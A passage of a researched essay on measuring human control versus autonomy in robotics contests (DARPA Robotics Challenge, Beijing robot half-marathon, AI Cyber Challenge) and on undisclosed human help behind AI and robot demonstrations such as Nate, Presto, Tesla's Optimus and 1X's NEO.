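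TRACLabs, a Texas company that placed sixth, made human control a design principle. Its final project report, *A Coordinated Control Architecture for Disaster Response Robots* (2016), describes "keeping the human operator in the loop as much as possible". The engineers wanted the operator to make all the high-level decisions, and focused their own work on problems such as managing the poor network connection. The operator's screen had separate tabs for moving single joints, placing individual steps and ordering a longer walk. This strategy earned the company a place among the funded finalists.

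### Why teams played safe

A Reddit commenter quoted by the a9t9 blogger had seen what some of the Atlas teams' systems could do away from the course. The commenter explained the human checks by saying that teams wanted to limit their risks because funding was at stake, so a team could have capable software and still choose not to trust it during a scored run. The operators the commenter watched also adjusted what the software proposed before sending it to the robot.

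A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this made sense. Suppose a task takes six actions in a row, and any mistake means a fall and a reset. The software gets each action right 95 per cent of the time by itself, and 99 per cent of the time if a person checks it first. The chance of getting through all six without a reset is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74 without checks, and 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94 with them.

If each check takes 20 seconds, all six take two minutes. Without them, the team has a 26 per cent chance of a five-minute penalty, an average loss of about 1.3 minutes. The checks therefore don't save time, but they cut the risk of losing the bonus point from 26 per cent to 6 per cent, and a single point separated the last team eligible for funding from the next three. A sensible team would make the checks if it expected to finish.

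Fallon and colleagues on MIT's team attributed the slow pace of the Trials largely to the single attempt allowed at each task and the heavy penalty for an intervention. They added that the scoring put completing the task ahead of both speed and the operator's mental load. They wanted DARPA to change this for the Finals by lowering the score for every transmission from the operators to the robot.

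The incentive did not always favour human control. A team short of time could gain points from software that was faster than its operators, if the software was reliable enough. Time was tight in the debris task, which Tartan Rescue finished with 51 seconds to spare and in which MIT scored its only point of the task in the last seconds. Human checks were also fallible. The MIT operator who rescued that point had earlier dropped a board at the robot's feet, and one of Tartan Rescue's doors slipped shut after a mistaken teleoperation command.

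A heavy human share at the Trials is weak evidence about what the robots' software could do. Some operators did work the software could not manage, such as pressing the button on MIT's drill, while others checked work it could probably have done alone most of the time. A spectator would have seen a robot waiting for a person in both cases.

### Where "the vast majority of tasks" comes from

Wikipedia's article on the challenge gives a much simpler account of the Trials, stating that "the robots were still teleoperated for the vast majority of tasks". Its only source for this is the post on the a9t9 blog whose author had first misread the word "intervention". A Wikipedia editor consulted the post on 5 January 2014, about two weeks after the event.

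The blogger had not counted tasks, and admitted to seeing "no way for myself to discover the true amount of teleoperation" short of watching some 16 hours of low-resolution video. The blogger relied heavily on strangers' comments in concluding that the robots were mostly toys. One commenter, on IEEE's robotics blog, said that some teams seemed to be using little more than a game controller and the basic software supplied with Atlas. The commenter was watching Lockheed Martin's Team Trooper clear debris and judged that, apart from the walking, the team was "100% teleoperating". This observation is specific, but it covers only one team at one task. The Slashdot commenter who had noticed the robots standing still thought their software was poor, but added, "I could be completely wrong".

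Wikipedia presents the blogger's impression as a statement about most of the tasks, and it omits the admission of ignorance and the Reddit comment about operators checking autonomous software.

The statement is poorly sourced but may still be true, and better-placed observers gave it some support. Templeton, who compared the Trials with the Finals in Robohub, called the amount of remote human operation in 2013 "very high". Fallon and colleagues wrote that many teams had been able to score highly using direct teleoperation. They were competitors who wanted DARPA to reward autonomy more, but they had done well in the contest they were criticising, and their own figures include plenty of human control.

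Five of the eight teams, however, had low-interaction ways of handling objects, and software planned the drill's path when MIT and Tartan Rescue cut the wall. Calling those cuts teleoperated would extend the word to any movement that a person had approved. A whole task is also too large a unit to label as teleoperated, because both teams switched between teleoperation and planned movements within a single task, sometimes within a minute.

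In the runs described in detail, people decided what the robot should do next, helped it recognise objects and approved many of its movements in advance. They also teleoperated it for some of the hardest parts. Teleoperation may well have taken up most of the time across all sixteen teams, but no one has published the figures needed to check. MIT and Tartan Rescue could chart their own runs because they had kept time-stamped data, and every operator's command passed through DARPA's equipment on its way to the robot.

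## How later contests limited or priced human control

For the Finals of June 2015, DARPA again restricted the operators' link and did not score what they sent over it. Pratt announced the rule changes a year ahead. The robots would have no safety tethers or power cords, so a robot that fell would hit the ground. They would have one hour for all eight tasks, instead of the half hour allowed for each task at the Trials in Florida. Robohub reported that they would also lose their network connection for "a substantial fraction of the time available", to prevent direct teleoperation. Pratt predicted that when robots fell, "humans will not be able to teleoperate the machine with any reasonable performance".

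### One second of pictures at a time

Eric Krotkov, Pratt and six colleagues wrote the official account of the event, which opens *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), edited by Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma. Like DARPA's 2012 draft rules, the account treats data use as a proxy for autonomy. But this time DARPA did not count data use in the score, even to break ties. Instead, it relied on a poor communications link to slow down teams that needed a lot of data.

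The rules divided the course into an outdoor part and an indoor part, although all of it was in fact in the open air.

| | "Outdoors" | "Indoors" |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Driving, getting out of the vehicle, door, stairs | Valve, wall, surprise task, rubble |
| Pictures and scans from robot to operators | About 300 megabits per second, without breaks | One-second bursts at the same rate, with blackouts of 1 to 30 seconds between them |
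| Commands and basic data, both ways | 9,600 bits per second | 9,600 bits per second |

The blackouts were longest at the start of a run, then their average length fell steadily until they stopped after about 45 minutes. Krotkov and colleagues explain that a more autonomous robot could make progress from the beginning, while a team that relied on simple teleoperation would struggle at first but could still score some points near the end.

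DARPA also fixed a weakness in the Trials' network setup, which had let data pile up when the data rate dropped. At the Finals, the equipment deleted any pictures still waiting when a blackout began, according to *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, an account by IWL, which supplied the network emulators.

Despite the blackouts, the operators could still receive plenty of pictures, though not always current ones. A one-second burst could carry 37.5 megabytes, enough for 750 pictures of 50 kilobytes each. Even with the longest blackouts, the link averaged nearly 10 megabits per second, about ten times the rate of a good minute at the Trials. But an operator nudging a robot's hand towards a valve might have to wait half a minute to see where the hand had gone.

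The narrow command link still allowed joint-by-joint control. At 9,600 bits per second, it could carry about ten full Atlas postures every second. The link ran in both directions and never closed, so the robot could also keep reporting its joint angles.

Several teams built their displays around that small, steady flow of data. *Perspectives on Human-Robot Team Performance* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2018) describes how operators placed a moving model of the robot inside the last three-dimensional scan they had received. Joint angles sent over the narrow link kept the model's posture current while the scan became outdated. IHMC's operators could mark the valve in the scan and then turn it with very few new pictures. This worked as long as the robot's estimate of its own position was accurate. If the estimate had drifted, the hand might make the correct grasping motion but miss the valve.

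Other teams adapted their software to the timing of the bursts. IWL reports that some compressed a complete picture and scan enough to send them in a third of a second, then sent three copies every second so that at least one would get through when the link opened. Others sent small probes to detect an opening, then used the narrow link to tell the robot to start transmitting. Both methods gave the operator a fresh view sooner without requiring the robot to decide anything new about the valve.

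### Three perfect scores

Twenty-three teams competed on 5 and 6 June. Each had one run a day, and the better run counted. Each completed task earned one point, and the time at which a team scored its last point broke ties. There was no longer a bonus for avoiding interventions, but a team that physically reset its robot had to wait at least ten minutes before continuing. Three teams completed all eight tasks, and KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million prize.

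| Team | Tasks completed | Time of last point (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 |

The robots were much faster than in Florida but still slow by human standards. In DARPA's informal tests, a person with no particular athletic ability finished the course in about two minutes. Robots fell 26 times in the official runs, and only Tartan Rescue's CHIMP got up by itself and carried on.

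Krotkov and colleagues warn that two runs per team left a great deal to chance, and that a confident ranking would have required ten or more. Differences of a point or a few minutes are therefore weak evidence about any team's methods.

### Whether the blackouts produced autonomy

DARPA intended the blackouts to favor the teams with the most autonomous robots, but the fourth-place finish of NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, raises doubt about whether they did. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, reported that nine people controlled NimbRo's robot during different tasks, and that one of them at some point wore a virtual-reality headset and steered with gestures. NimbRo did not attempt the stairs, so its seven points included all four indoor tasks. It had finished those tasks by the 34th minute, while the blackouts were still running.

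MIT's operators, by contrast, could mark roughly where they expected a lever to be, and the robot then planned its own movements, Knight wrote. Team leader Russ Tedrake kept to this approach even though more frequent human input might have been quicker, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*. MIT also earned seven points but took 16 minutes longer.

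Two teams are weak evidence, especially since MIT's robot walked on two legs and NimbRo's had wheels on its legs, but a larger study reached a similar conclusion. The researchers who had watched the control rooms in Florida returned for the Finals, where 20 of the 23 teams let them in (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*). According to Boston Engineering (2022), the company that led the study, a team's success did not depend on how much autonomy it used. Some successful teams changed how their operators worked to fit the data limits, while others ignored the limits. The teams' data use also showed little correlation between autonomy and performance.

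IWL's staff, who monitored the network, had the opposite impression. The more successful robots seemed to use the least data, which the staff took as a sign of greater autonomy. The researchers' account deserves more weight because they were in the control rooms and could see what the operators were doing, and IWL's staff published no figures.

According to Boston Engineering's summary, well-trained teams that simulated a movement before the robot carried it out were more than two and a half times as successful at completing tasks as teams without these advantages. The robot's body also mattered a great deal. Norton and colleagues separated robots that could stand without actively balancing, usually on wheels, tracks or four legs, from those that could not. The stable robots took four of the top five places, and none fell while handling an object. On average, they needed half the typical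 time for the valve, while the others needed about a fifth more than typical. With differences this large between bodies, a modest benefit from autonomy would be hard to detect.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), TRACLabs and Lockheed Martin's Team Trooper all used the same robot, an Atlas. Trooper's operator could state a goal and let the software assemble the steps and try a new sequence if one failed. Trooper finished 18th, which Lockheed Martin's *Trusted Remote Operation of Proximate Emergency Robots (TROOPER)* (2015) attributes to weaknesses in the underlying controls and time lost while driving. TRACLabs, which had again kept people in the loop as much as possible, came ninth. IHMC came second with an approach that its *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) presents as teamwork. Trooper's planner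 may have been excellent, but a planner has few chances to earn points on a robot that can't walk reliably.

The blackouts may still have made every team more autonomous than it would have been with a perfect link. Comparing teams at the Finals cannot reveal an effect that all of them shared. Krotkov and colleagues believe the programme advanced supervised autonomy, but testing whether the blackouts were responsible would have required running the same teams with and without them.

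### Pratt's puppets

Pratt told Knight that the robots were "incredibly dumb" and "mostly just puppets." He was talking to a journalist at the end of a long weekend, but he had designed the contest and had no obvious reason to belittle its results.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues from the WPI-CMU team, gives a more detailed picture. They asked other teams to report voluntarily how much autonomy they had used and why things had gone wrong, partly because of a claim in the Japanese press that Japan's robots had done badly for lack of autonomy.

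They concluded that no robot was fully teleoperated and none was fully autonomous, even within a single task. Typically, the operator marked the valve in a picture or scan. In many teams, software then worked out its exact position and size, and the robot carried out a plan that its engineers had written for that kind of valve. If all went well, the operator did nothing else. No robot could take an order such as "Turn valve 204 counterclockwise", look up the valve on a map of the building and find a suitable way to turn it. Most teams had only one plan per task, because they knew in advance what the doors and valves would look like.

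In their preface to the book on the Finals, Spenko and colleagues describe more human control. They write that the teams chose conservative teleoperation and that generally only the simplest actions, such as reaching for a valve, ran without direct operator intervention. They attribute this to the difficulty of the problem and to the rules, under which the blackouts were predictable, DARPA did not limit the number of operators, and the teams could practise the small number of possible tasks.

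The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Atkeson and colleagues describe what an operator did when everything went according to plan. Things often went wrong, and a person then had to take over. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Small changes also disrupted behaviours that had worked well in practice. KAIST, for example, had trouble because the drill bit at the Finals was slightly longer than the one it had trained with.

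"Puppets" is a fair word for the robots in that they waited for a person to tell them what to do next, but it describes their movements less well. Software kept the Atlas robots balanced, and when MIT's robot sensed that it was about to fall, it could put out a foot on its own to catch itself, faster than anyone in the control room could have reacted.

Spectators at the Finals had no better way than in 2013 to tell when a robot was acting autonomously. Knight noted this difficulty, and Robohub called the amount of teleoperation there a "lesser-known fact".

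Unplanned network failures tested the robots more severely than the blackouts did. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where the connection was supposed to be perfect, and the lost time counted against the team. As Atkeson and colleagues understood it, CHIMP also lost its connection during several tasks, including the drive, and crashed the car. They thought either robot could easily have had a routine for handling a lost connection. CHIMP, for example, could have stopped the car or even driven the whole course by itself.

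Neither team had prepared for this, and DARPA's rules gave them little reason to. During the official blackouts the narrow link stayed open, so an operator could always send a stop command. Atkeson and colleagues write that the teams relied too much on the operator and this link to make up for weak perception and autonomy. A contest that sometimes cut both links would have rewarded robots that could operate on their own, at least for a minute.

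### The case for scoring the team

There is a good argument that all this misses the purpose of the contest. DARPA had announced that the $2 million would go to the team that best demonstrated "human-supervised robot technology for disaster response", so a score that included the humans measured the right thing. Pratt made this point to a defence-industry audience in August 2014. After presenting the Trials results, he showed a slide headed "What's Really Happening: Human-Robot Synergy", followed by a close-up of the operators.

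People who build robots for emergencies tend to agree that when a valve has to be shut before a reactor building explodes, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program chose the grip. Anthony Stentz, who led Tartan Rescue, told Knight that the real advance was in robots and humans working together, each doing what it was good at. KAIST's In So Kweon, who was responsible for the winning robot's sensors, also credited a good balance between human and robot. IHMC let its operators take more control when the robot seemed stuck or a simulation predicted trouble, and a penalty for doing so would have punished good judgement.

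The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had made a more general version of the argument in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Robin Murphy, who later surveyed the teams at the Trials, co-chaired the task force that wrote it. The report criticised the widespread habit of placing machines on a fixed scale of levels, from fully manual to fully autonomous. Such scales encourage designers to treat autonomy as a property of the machine alone, when it depends on how people and the machine divide a particular job, and that division can change from minute to minute. The board advised the Pentagon to abandon the levels and examine how people and machines shared each decision.

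The robots in this contest support the criticism. At the Trials, CHIMP turned a valve along a planned path and then moved away from it under teleoperation, so any single level for the task would have been wrong. Norton and colleagues avoided the problem by rating separate activities. For handling objects, they distinguished operators who started a prepared action with a click, operators who steered the robot's hand while software worked out the joints, and operators who set the joints themselves. For walking, the methods ranged from picking a destination to placing every footstep. They rated how much effort each method took, which Boston Engineering cautions is not necessarily a measure of autonomy.

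The argument for team scoring is sound when the aim is to judge the whole system. A fire service that wants to buy a rescue system should look at what the robot and its operators achieve together, on a realistic course and over a realistic communications link. But the board objects to reducing the division of labour between robot and operators to one number, which is a reason to record it in more detail, not to omit it as a team score does.

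The fire service would soon need that detail too, because it would be buying the robot without the operators who had won the contest. Atkeson and colleagues say that only people who had practised for months could control these robots, and that even they made mistakes. Norton and colleagues found that the teams had designed most of their screens for the developers who would be using them. DARPA had originally wanted robots that people without robotics training could run. We can't tell from KAIST's score at the Finals how many of the eight tasks, if any, a firefighter could complete with its robot after a day's instruction.

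The buyer would also want to know what happens when the connection fails completely, how many people a shift requires and whether the robot can cope with an unfamiliar valve. The surprise task was a limited test of the last question. It was a lever on the first day and a plug on the second, and the teams learned which only the day before. They used much the same methods for both, usually marking the object in a scan and steering the hand towards it. The plug took twice as long on average as the lever, and no robot that dropped the plug tried to pick it up again.

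### Dividing by the number of operators

A contest can also lower a team's score for using human help. In 2001 and 2002, RoboCup Rescue, in which robots search a mock disaster site for victims, divided each team's score by its number of operators. In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Holly Yanco, who later studied the Trials, and Jill Drury describe three years of observing operators at a similar contest.

In its simplest form, if *V* is the value of the victims a team finds and *N* is the number of its operators, the score is

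*V* / *N*

A team that earns 12 points keeps all 12 if it used one operator, but only 4 if it used three. This rule makes sense for a rescue service, which has few people to spare. It also gives engineers a strong reason to let one person supervise several robots, which is hardly possible if each robot needs constant steering.

The divisor counts operators, however, and some operators do much more work than others. One who sets every joint by hand counts the same as one who sends a single command and watches. A team could improve its score by replacing three average operators with one excellent one, or by giving that person a better joystick, without changing the robot's software. The formula is also undefined for a robot with no operator, because it would divide by zero. Dividing by *N* + 1 fixes this, and a team that goes from one operator to none then doubles its score.

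The judges would also need to decide who counts as an operator. Norton and colleagues distinguished active operators from passive ones, and teams with fixed seats from teams whose members took turns. NimbRo's nine people worked on different tasks, so it is unclear whether a judge should count all nine or only the largest number working at once. Dividing by nine would cut NimbRo's seven points at the Finals to less than one, ranking it below a team that drove the car with a single operator and then gave up. Such a rule rewards teams for attempting little with few people. Boston Engineering also found no simple relationship between the number of operators and performance, which is another reason not to use a head count to measure what the robot contributes.

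### Beijing's surcharge on remote control

At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, people jogged beside many of the robots with handheld controllers. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, finished in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds by following a human runner who carried a signalling device. For the April 2026 race, the organisers separated remotely controlled robots from those that navigated by themselves, and penalised the remotely controlled ones by multiplying their times by 1.2.

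The rule decided the race. The phone maker Honor had robots of both kinds, and a remotely controlled one crossed the line first, after 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The surcharge raised its time to

48:19 × 1.2 ≈ 57:59

and the title went to a self-navigating Honor robot that had taken 50:26. To keep its lead, the remotely controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes. Since the two were only about 4 per cent apart, a surcharge of 5 per cent would have produced the same winner, and one of 4 per cent would not.

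Unlike DARPA's points, the ranking shows spectators that remote control matters, and the two unadjusted times show what each machine achieved. But the factor of 1.2 is a policy choice that reflects how much the organisers wanted to encourage autonomous navigation. Nothing suggests that remote control makes a robot exactly 20 per cent faster. The penalty is also the same whether an operator steers through every bend or corrects the robot's course twice.

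A team can avoid the penalty with very limited autonomy. The organisers publish the route, so engineers can map it, choose the best line through each bend and load the result into the robot before the start. The robot must still keep its balance, locate itself and stay on the line, which is hard at that speed, but people have already made most of the decisions about where to run. Similarly, nobody steered Tiangong Ultra with a joystick in its 2025 run, but a person chose its path by running ahead of it. Whether such a robot navigates by itself depends on how the rules define autonomous navigation.

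### Locking the teams out

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge returned to the desert races' ban on human help during the run. It tested AI systems that find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven teams' systems examined code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Teams submitted their finished systems before the scored round and could not assist them once it began. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, led by the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the first prize of $4 million.

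Here a point does establish that the system worked without an operator, because no human had any control during the round. Nobody had to estimate the human share of control from data traffic or a head count. Excluding operators is much easier with software than with robots. DARPA could run every system on computers the teams could not access, and a crashed program, unlike a fallen robot, does not need a person to pick it up.

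The ban applied only after the start. Beforehand, the engineers could study earlier rounds, guess which kinds of flaw DARPA was likely to plant and write special routines for them. They could also include conventional tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails and don't need an AI model. A team that did this thoroughly might beat one whose models reasoned better about code. Its system would still have run alone, as a robot can walk alone with every footstep loaded in advance, but much of the expertise would have come from people.

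A complete ban also loses some information that the robotics contests kept. At the Finals, a team could reset a fallen robot, accept the delay and still show what the robot could do on the remaining tasks. In a locked contest, a system that stops early because of a trivial fault earns nothing more, even if one restart would have let it finish the round.

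## Human help in demonstrations of robots and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

DARPA could prevent the teams from intervening during the AI Cyber Challenge final because it controlled the computers and wrote the rules. Demonstrations of robots and AI agents rarely have such safeguards. When a company shows its product to investors, or a mathematician publishes a proof found with an AI model, people may have helped at many points, and the audience usually relies on the company or mathematician to disclose it.

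### Where a person can help an agent

When someone asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a program, people can contribute before, during and after the run. Most of these contributions had some counterpart at the Trials. One contribution is the scaffold, which consists of the software, prompts and tools that people build around a model so that it can act as an agent.

| Contribution | Example with a bug | Counterpart at the Trials |
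|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Picking a bug that the agent can probably fix | DARPA chose the tasks and published the layouts |
| Building the scaffold | Writing instructions and giving the agent tools to search and test the code | Teams wrote planners and scripts, and some prepared footsteps in advance |
| Steering during the run | Pointing out the faulty file | Operators chose footsteps, grasps and joint angles |
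| Approving actions | Reading each command before the agent runs it | MIT's operators approved each cut in the wall |
| Restarting and selecting among runs | Running the agent ten times and showing the best run | Teams reset fallen robots, but had only one attempt at each task |
| Repairing the output | Rewriting the part of the fix that fails | No close counterpart, since the robot had to turn the valve itself |
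| Checking the output | Testing whether the bug is gone | Operators looked through the cameras, and judges awarded the points |

Only the reset counted as an intervention under the Trials' rules. All the other help was free.

Selecting among runs matters much more for software than it did for the robots, because another attempt costs so little. If an agent fixes the bug in one run out of five, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is

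1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Someone could post an uncut recording of the successful run, with no human input, and still badly mislead viewers about what would happen if they tried it once themselves.

Checking an agent's work becomes a form of steering when the person tells the agent that one test still fails and asks it to try again. A person who only confirms that a finished fix works has added nothing to it.

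### The shopping app Nate

Nate was a New York start-up that promised its app would use AI to complete online checkouts. When a user tapped "buy" on a pair of sneakers, for example, the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 and ran it until it closed in January 2023.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him over the same conduct. He has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, and the government's claims about what happened inside the company are allegations.

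In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger used hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines to complete purchases by hand. According to prosecutors, the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". They say that Saniger restricted access to a Nate dashboard showing this rate and told employees to keep the figure secret.

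According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked how often "a human needs to get involved". In February 2020 Saniger allegedly answered that the success rate for "the automation piece only" ranged from 93 to 97 per cent, and was above 99 per cent for the company's target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all the orders at the time. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks after his answer and another $5.4 million in 2021.

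The same employee had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

In the autumn of 2021, after raising about $34 million in its second round, Nate began to use bots, programs that fill in the checkout pages of particular websites. The SEC accepts that the app then completed a significant portion of orders without manual work. But a bot works only on sites that engineers have prepared it for, and Saniger had told investors that Nate's neural networks could use websites as consumers do. A bot's purchase is autonomous in that nobody helps during the run, but it doesn't support the claim about neural networks. An investor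 would therefore have needed to ask whether people were involved and what kind of software did the rest.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's note from mid-2026, describes both cases as still at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September 2026, and a status conference was set for 5 November. The firm called it the first case over a company's AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

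### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent. In January 2025 the SEC found these claims false or misleading (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). These are findings, unlike the allegations against Saniger, but no court has tested them because Presto settled without admitting or denying them.

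The first version that ran on Presto's own technology, from September 2022, turned the customer's speech into text. A worker in the Philippines, India or elsewhere read the text and entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The system could not process any order without a worker. In June 2023, Presto began to pilot a more advanced version that could complete some orders by itself, but workers still had to enter about 70 per cent of all orders.

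Presto could report such a high rate because it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. At a restaurant with the first version and a reported rate of 95 per cent, staff stepped in for five of every 100 orders, while workers abroad entered all 100. The non-intervention rate in the ordinary sense was therefore zero.

Readers of the Trials' scores could likewise mistake a run without an "intervention" for a run without human control, but DARPA showed its operators in the broadcast. Presto used "non-intervention" interchangeably with "automated order completion", which made the misreading almost unavoidable, and some of its executives knew this. In October 2022, one warned colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another raised the concern that Presto was quoting its figures to investors without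 disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

The rates also did not show another company's contribution. Until September 2022, every unit in restaurants ran on technology supplied by Hi Auto. The SEC found that the early figures came from Hi Auto and that Presto had not verified them.

In August 2023, Presto was still claiming that its drive-thru system took over 95 per cent of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* The company corrected this in stages that autumn, after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders, and in November that over 70 per cent of orders needed them. In December it explained that the 70 per cent applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that workers handled every order at most of the others. It also put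 its average non-intervention rate at 85 per cent, which was below its earlier claim even though it counted only interventions by restaurant staff.

The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but did not fine the company. It said that it had considered Presto's finances and cooperation.

### Optimus behind the bar

Tesla brought about twenty of its Optimus humanoid robots to an invitation-only event in Burbank, California, on 10 October 2024. The robots walked among the guests, danced, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. Chief executive Elon Musk told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, mow the lawn, serve drinks and do "whatever you can think of".

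*Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times, notes that Musk did not mention on the webcast that people were helping the robots. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Tesla employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions with guests, while AI controlled the robots' walking. One source said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to get the software ready.

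The first acknowledgement from Tesla's side came six days after the event. Milan Kovac, an engineer on the Optimus programme, wrote on X that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). In a fuller account reported by Notebookcheck, Kovac said the robots had walked and danced on their own for four hours and had needed help with more complex tasks.

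Kovac and the unnamed sources therefore agree on how people and machines divided the work. But all of them were close to Tesla, and "to some extent" could mean that a person moved the robot's fingers around every glass or only chose which glass to pick up. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by Axios concluded that the event had mainly demonstrated the robots' "degrees of freedom and agility". That is a fair reading, because pouring a beer without spilling it shows what a robot's hand can do even when a person controls it, much as the Trials showed what the teleoperated robots' arms and legs could do.

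Tesla posted a video the day after Kovac's message. At the end, people point at bottled drinks and bags of popcorn, and an Optimus hands them what they want. Bloomberg's *Musk counters Tesla bot blowback with video asserting progress* (2024) reports that the robot had needed human help with this at the event. Tesla credited AI with the robot's new skills. Even if nobody controlled the robot during filming, a video of less than 90 seconds doesn't show how many attempts Tesla recorded, or how Optimus would do at a crowded party.

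Similar doubts returned in December 2025, when an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Some viewers of the video thought the movement looked like an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, could not establish what had happened, and Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The gesture suggests that someone was operating the robot but does not prove it. Tesla had trained its robots with workers who wore motion-capture suits and headsets, so the robot could conceivably have learned the movement from one of them.

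Two months earlier, Musk had written that another Optimus, shown practising martial arts in a video, was "AI, not tele-operated". He also told investors that nobody had controlled the robot that performed kung fu at a film premiere. Both statements may be true, but viewers had only his word for them, and it was less credible after the event in Burbank.

### NEO and its remote experts

The company 1X opened orders for its home robot, NEO, in late October 2025. 1X asked $20,000 for early access, with the first deliveries in 2026, and offered a subscription at $499 a month.

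Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO for the launch. She wrote that a person with a virtual-reality headset was controlling the robot, and that it nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo*, 2025). Merritt (2025) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of the tasks in her test autonomously.

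Unlike Tesla, 1X told customers about human help from the beginning. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy" and gives the example "Get the door", nearly the same command DARPA used in 2012 to explain task-level autonomy. For "Laundry", 1X offers a "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which an employee can "remotely supervise" tasks the robot doesn't know.

If the expert moves the robot's arms through a headset, as the operator in Stern's test did, the expert is teleoperating the robot, and "supervise" understates the work. A customer might expect an occasional correction but get a remote worker who does the entire wash.

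Even an owner who doesn't mind who folds the clothes has to book human help in advance and let a stranger look around the room through the robot's cameras. 1X must also employ enough people to provide this help. The company expects these sessions to teach NEO new abilities, so the share of the work done by people should fall over time, and an October 2025 test of the robot may soon be out of date.

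### A correct proof and an autonomous one

Nate's test purchase went through, and Presto's customers got their burgers. Both results were right, however little of the work the AI had done. In mathematics, too, a correct result doesn't show how much of the work the AI did, even though people can check the result with far more certainty.

A mathematician might work on a hard problem with an AI model and publish a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

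A proof in Lean starts with a precise statement of the theorem. Each later step must follow from the axioms or earlier results by a fixed set of rules. A small program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and that nobody has added an extra assumption.

A proof that passes these checks is correct, but the kernel checks each step the same way whether the mathematician or the model thought of it. Suppose the mathematician adds that she chose the approach and the model worked out most of the details. That would mean she steered the model a good deal at first and less later, but it wouldn't show whether the decisive idea came early or late, or whether the model would have found a workable approach without her.

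A person typing one line every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than three years to write a ten-million-line proof. If a proof that long appeared after a few months' work, software must have written most of it. But length is a much weaker measure of who did the thinking, because one good suggestion can lead to a great many lines.

Researchers can also state outright who had the ideas. For example, three computer scientists might publish a new algorithm and write that an AI model produced the main ideas with minimal intellectual input from people, and that they themselves checked and simplified the result.

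Their statement would be better evidence of autonomy than a company's praise for its own product, because researchers build their careers on their ideas and these three would be giving away credit for the main ones. But "minimal" still leaves room for some human input, and "intellectual" narrows the claim. Someone who told the model to keep going, restarted it after a dead end or picked the most promising of several attempts might reasonably not call that intellectual input, yet any of these could determine whether the algorithm was found. Someone also has to recognise that the problem is worth attempting, although this takes little insight for a famous open problem.

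The human share is harder still to define when AI agents formalise a proof that people have already found, which means writing it out in a language such as Lean. Take Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s and repaired a gap in the argument with Richard Taylor. Suppose that one researcher directs 40 AI agents to formalise the proof, and that they finish in ten days.

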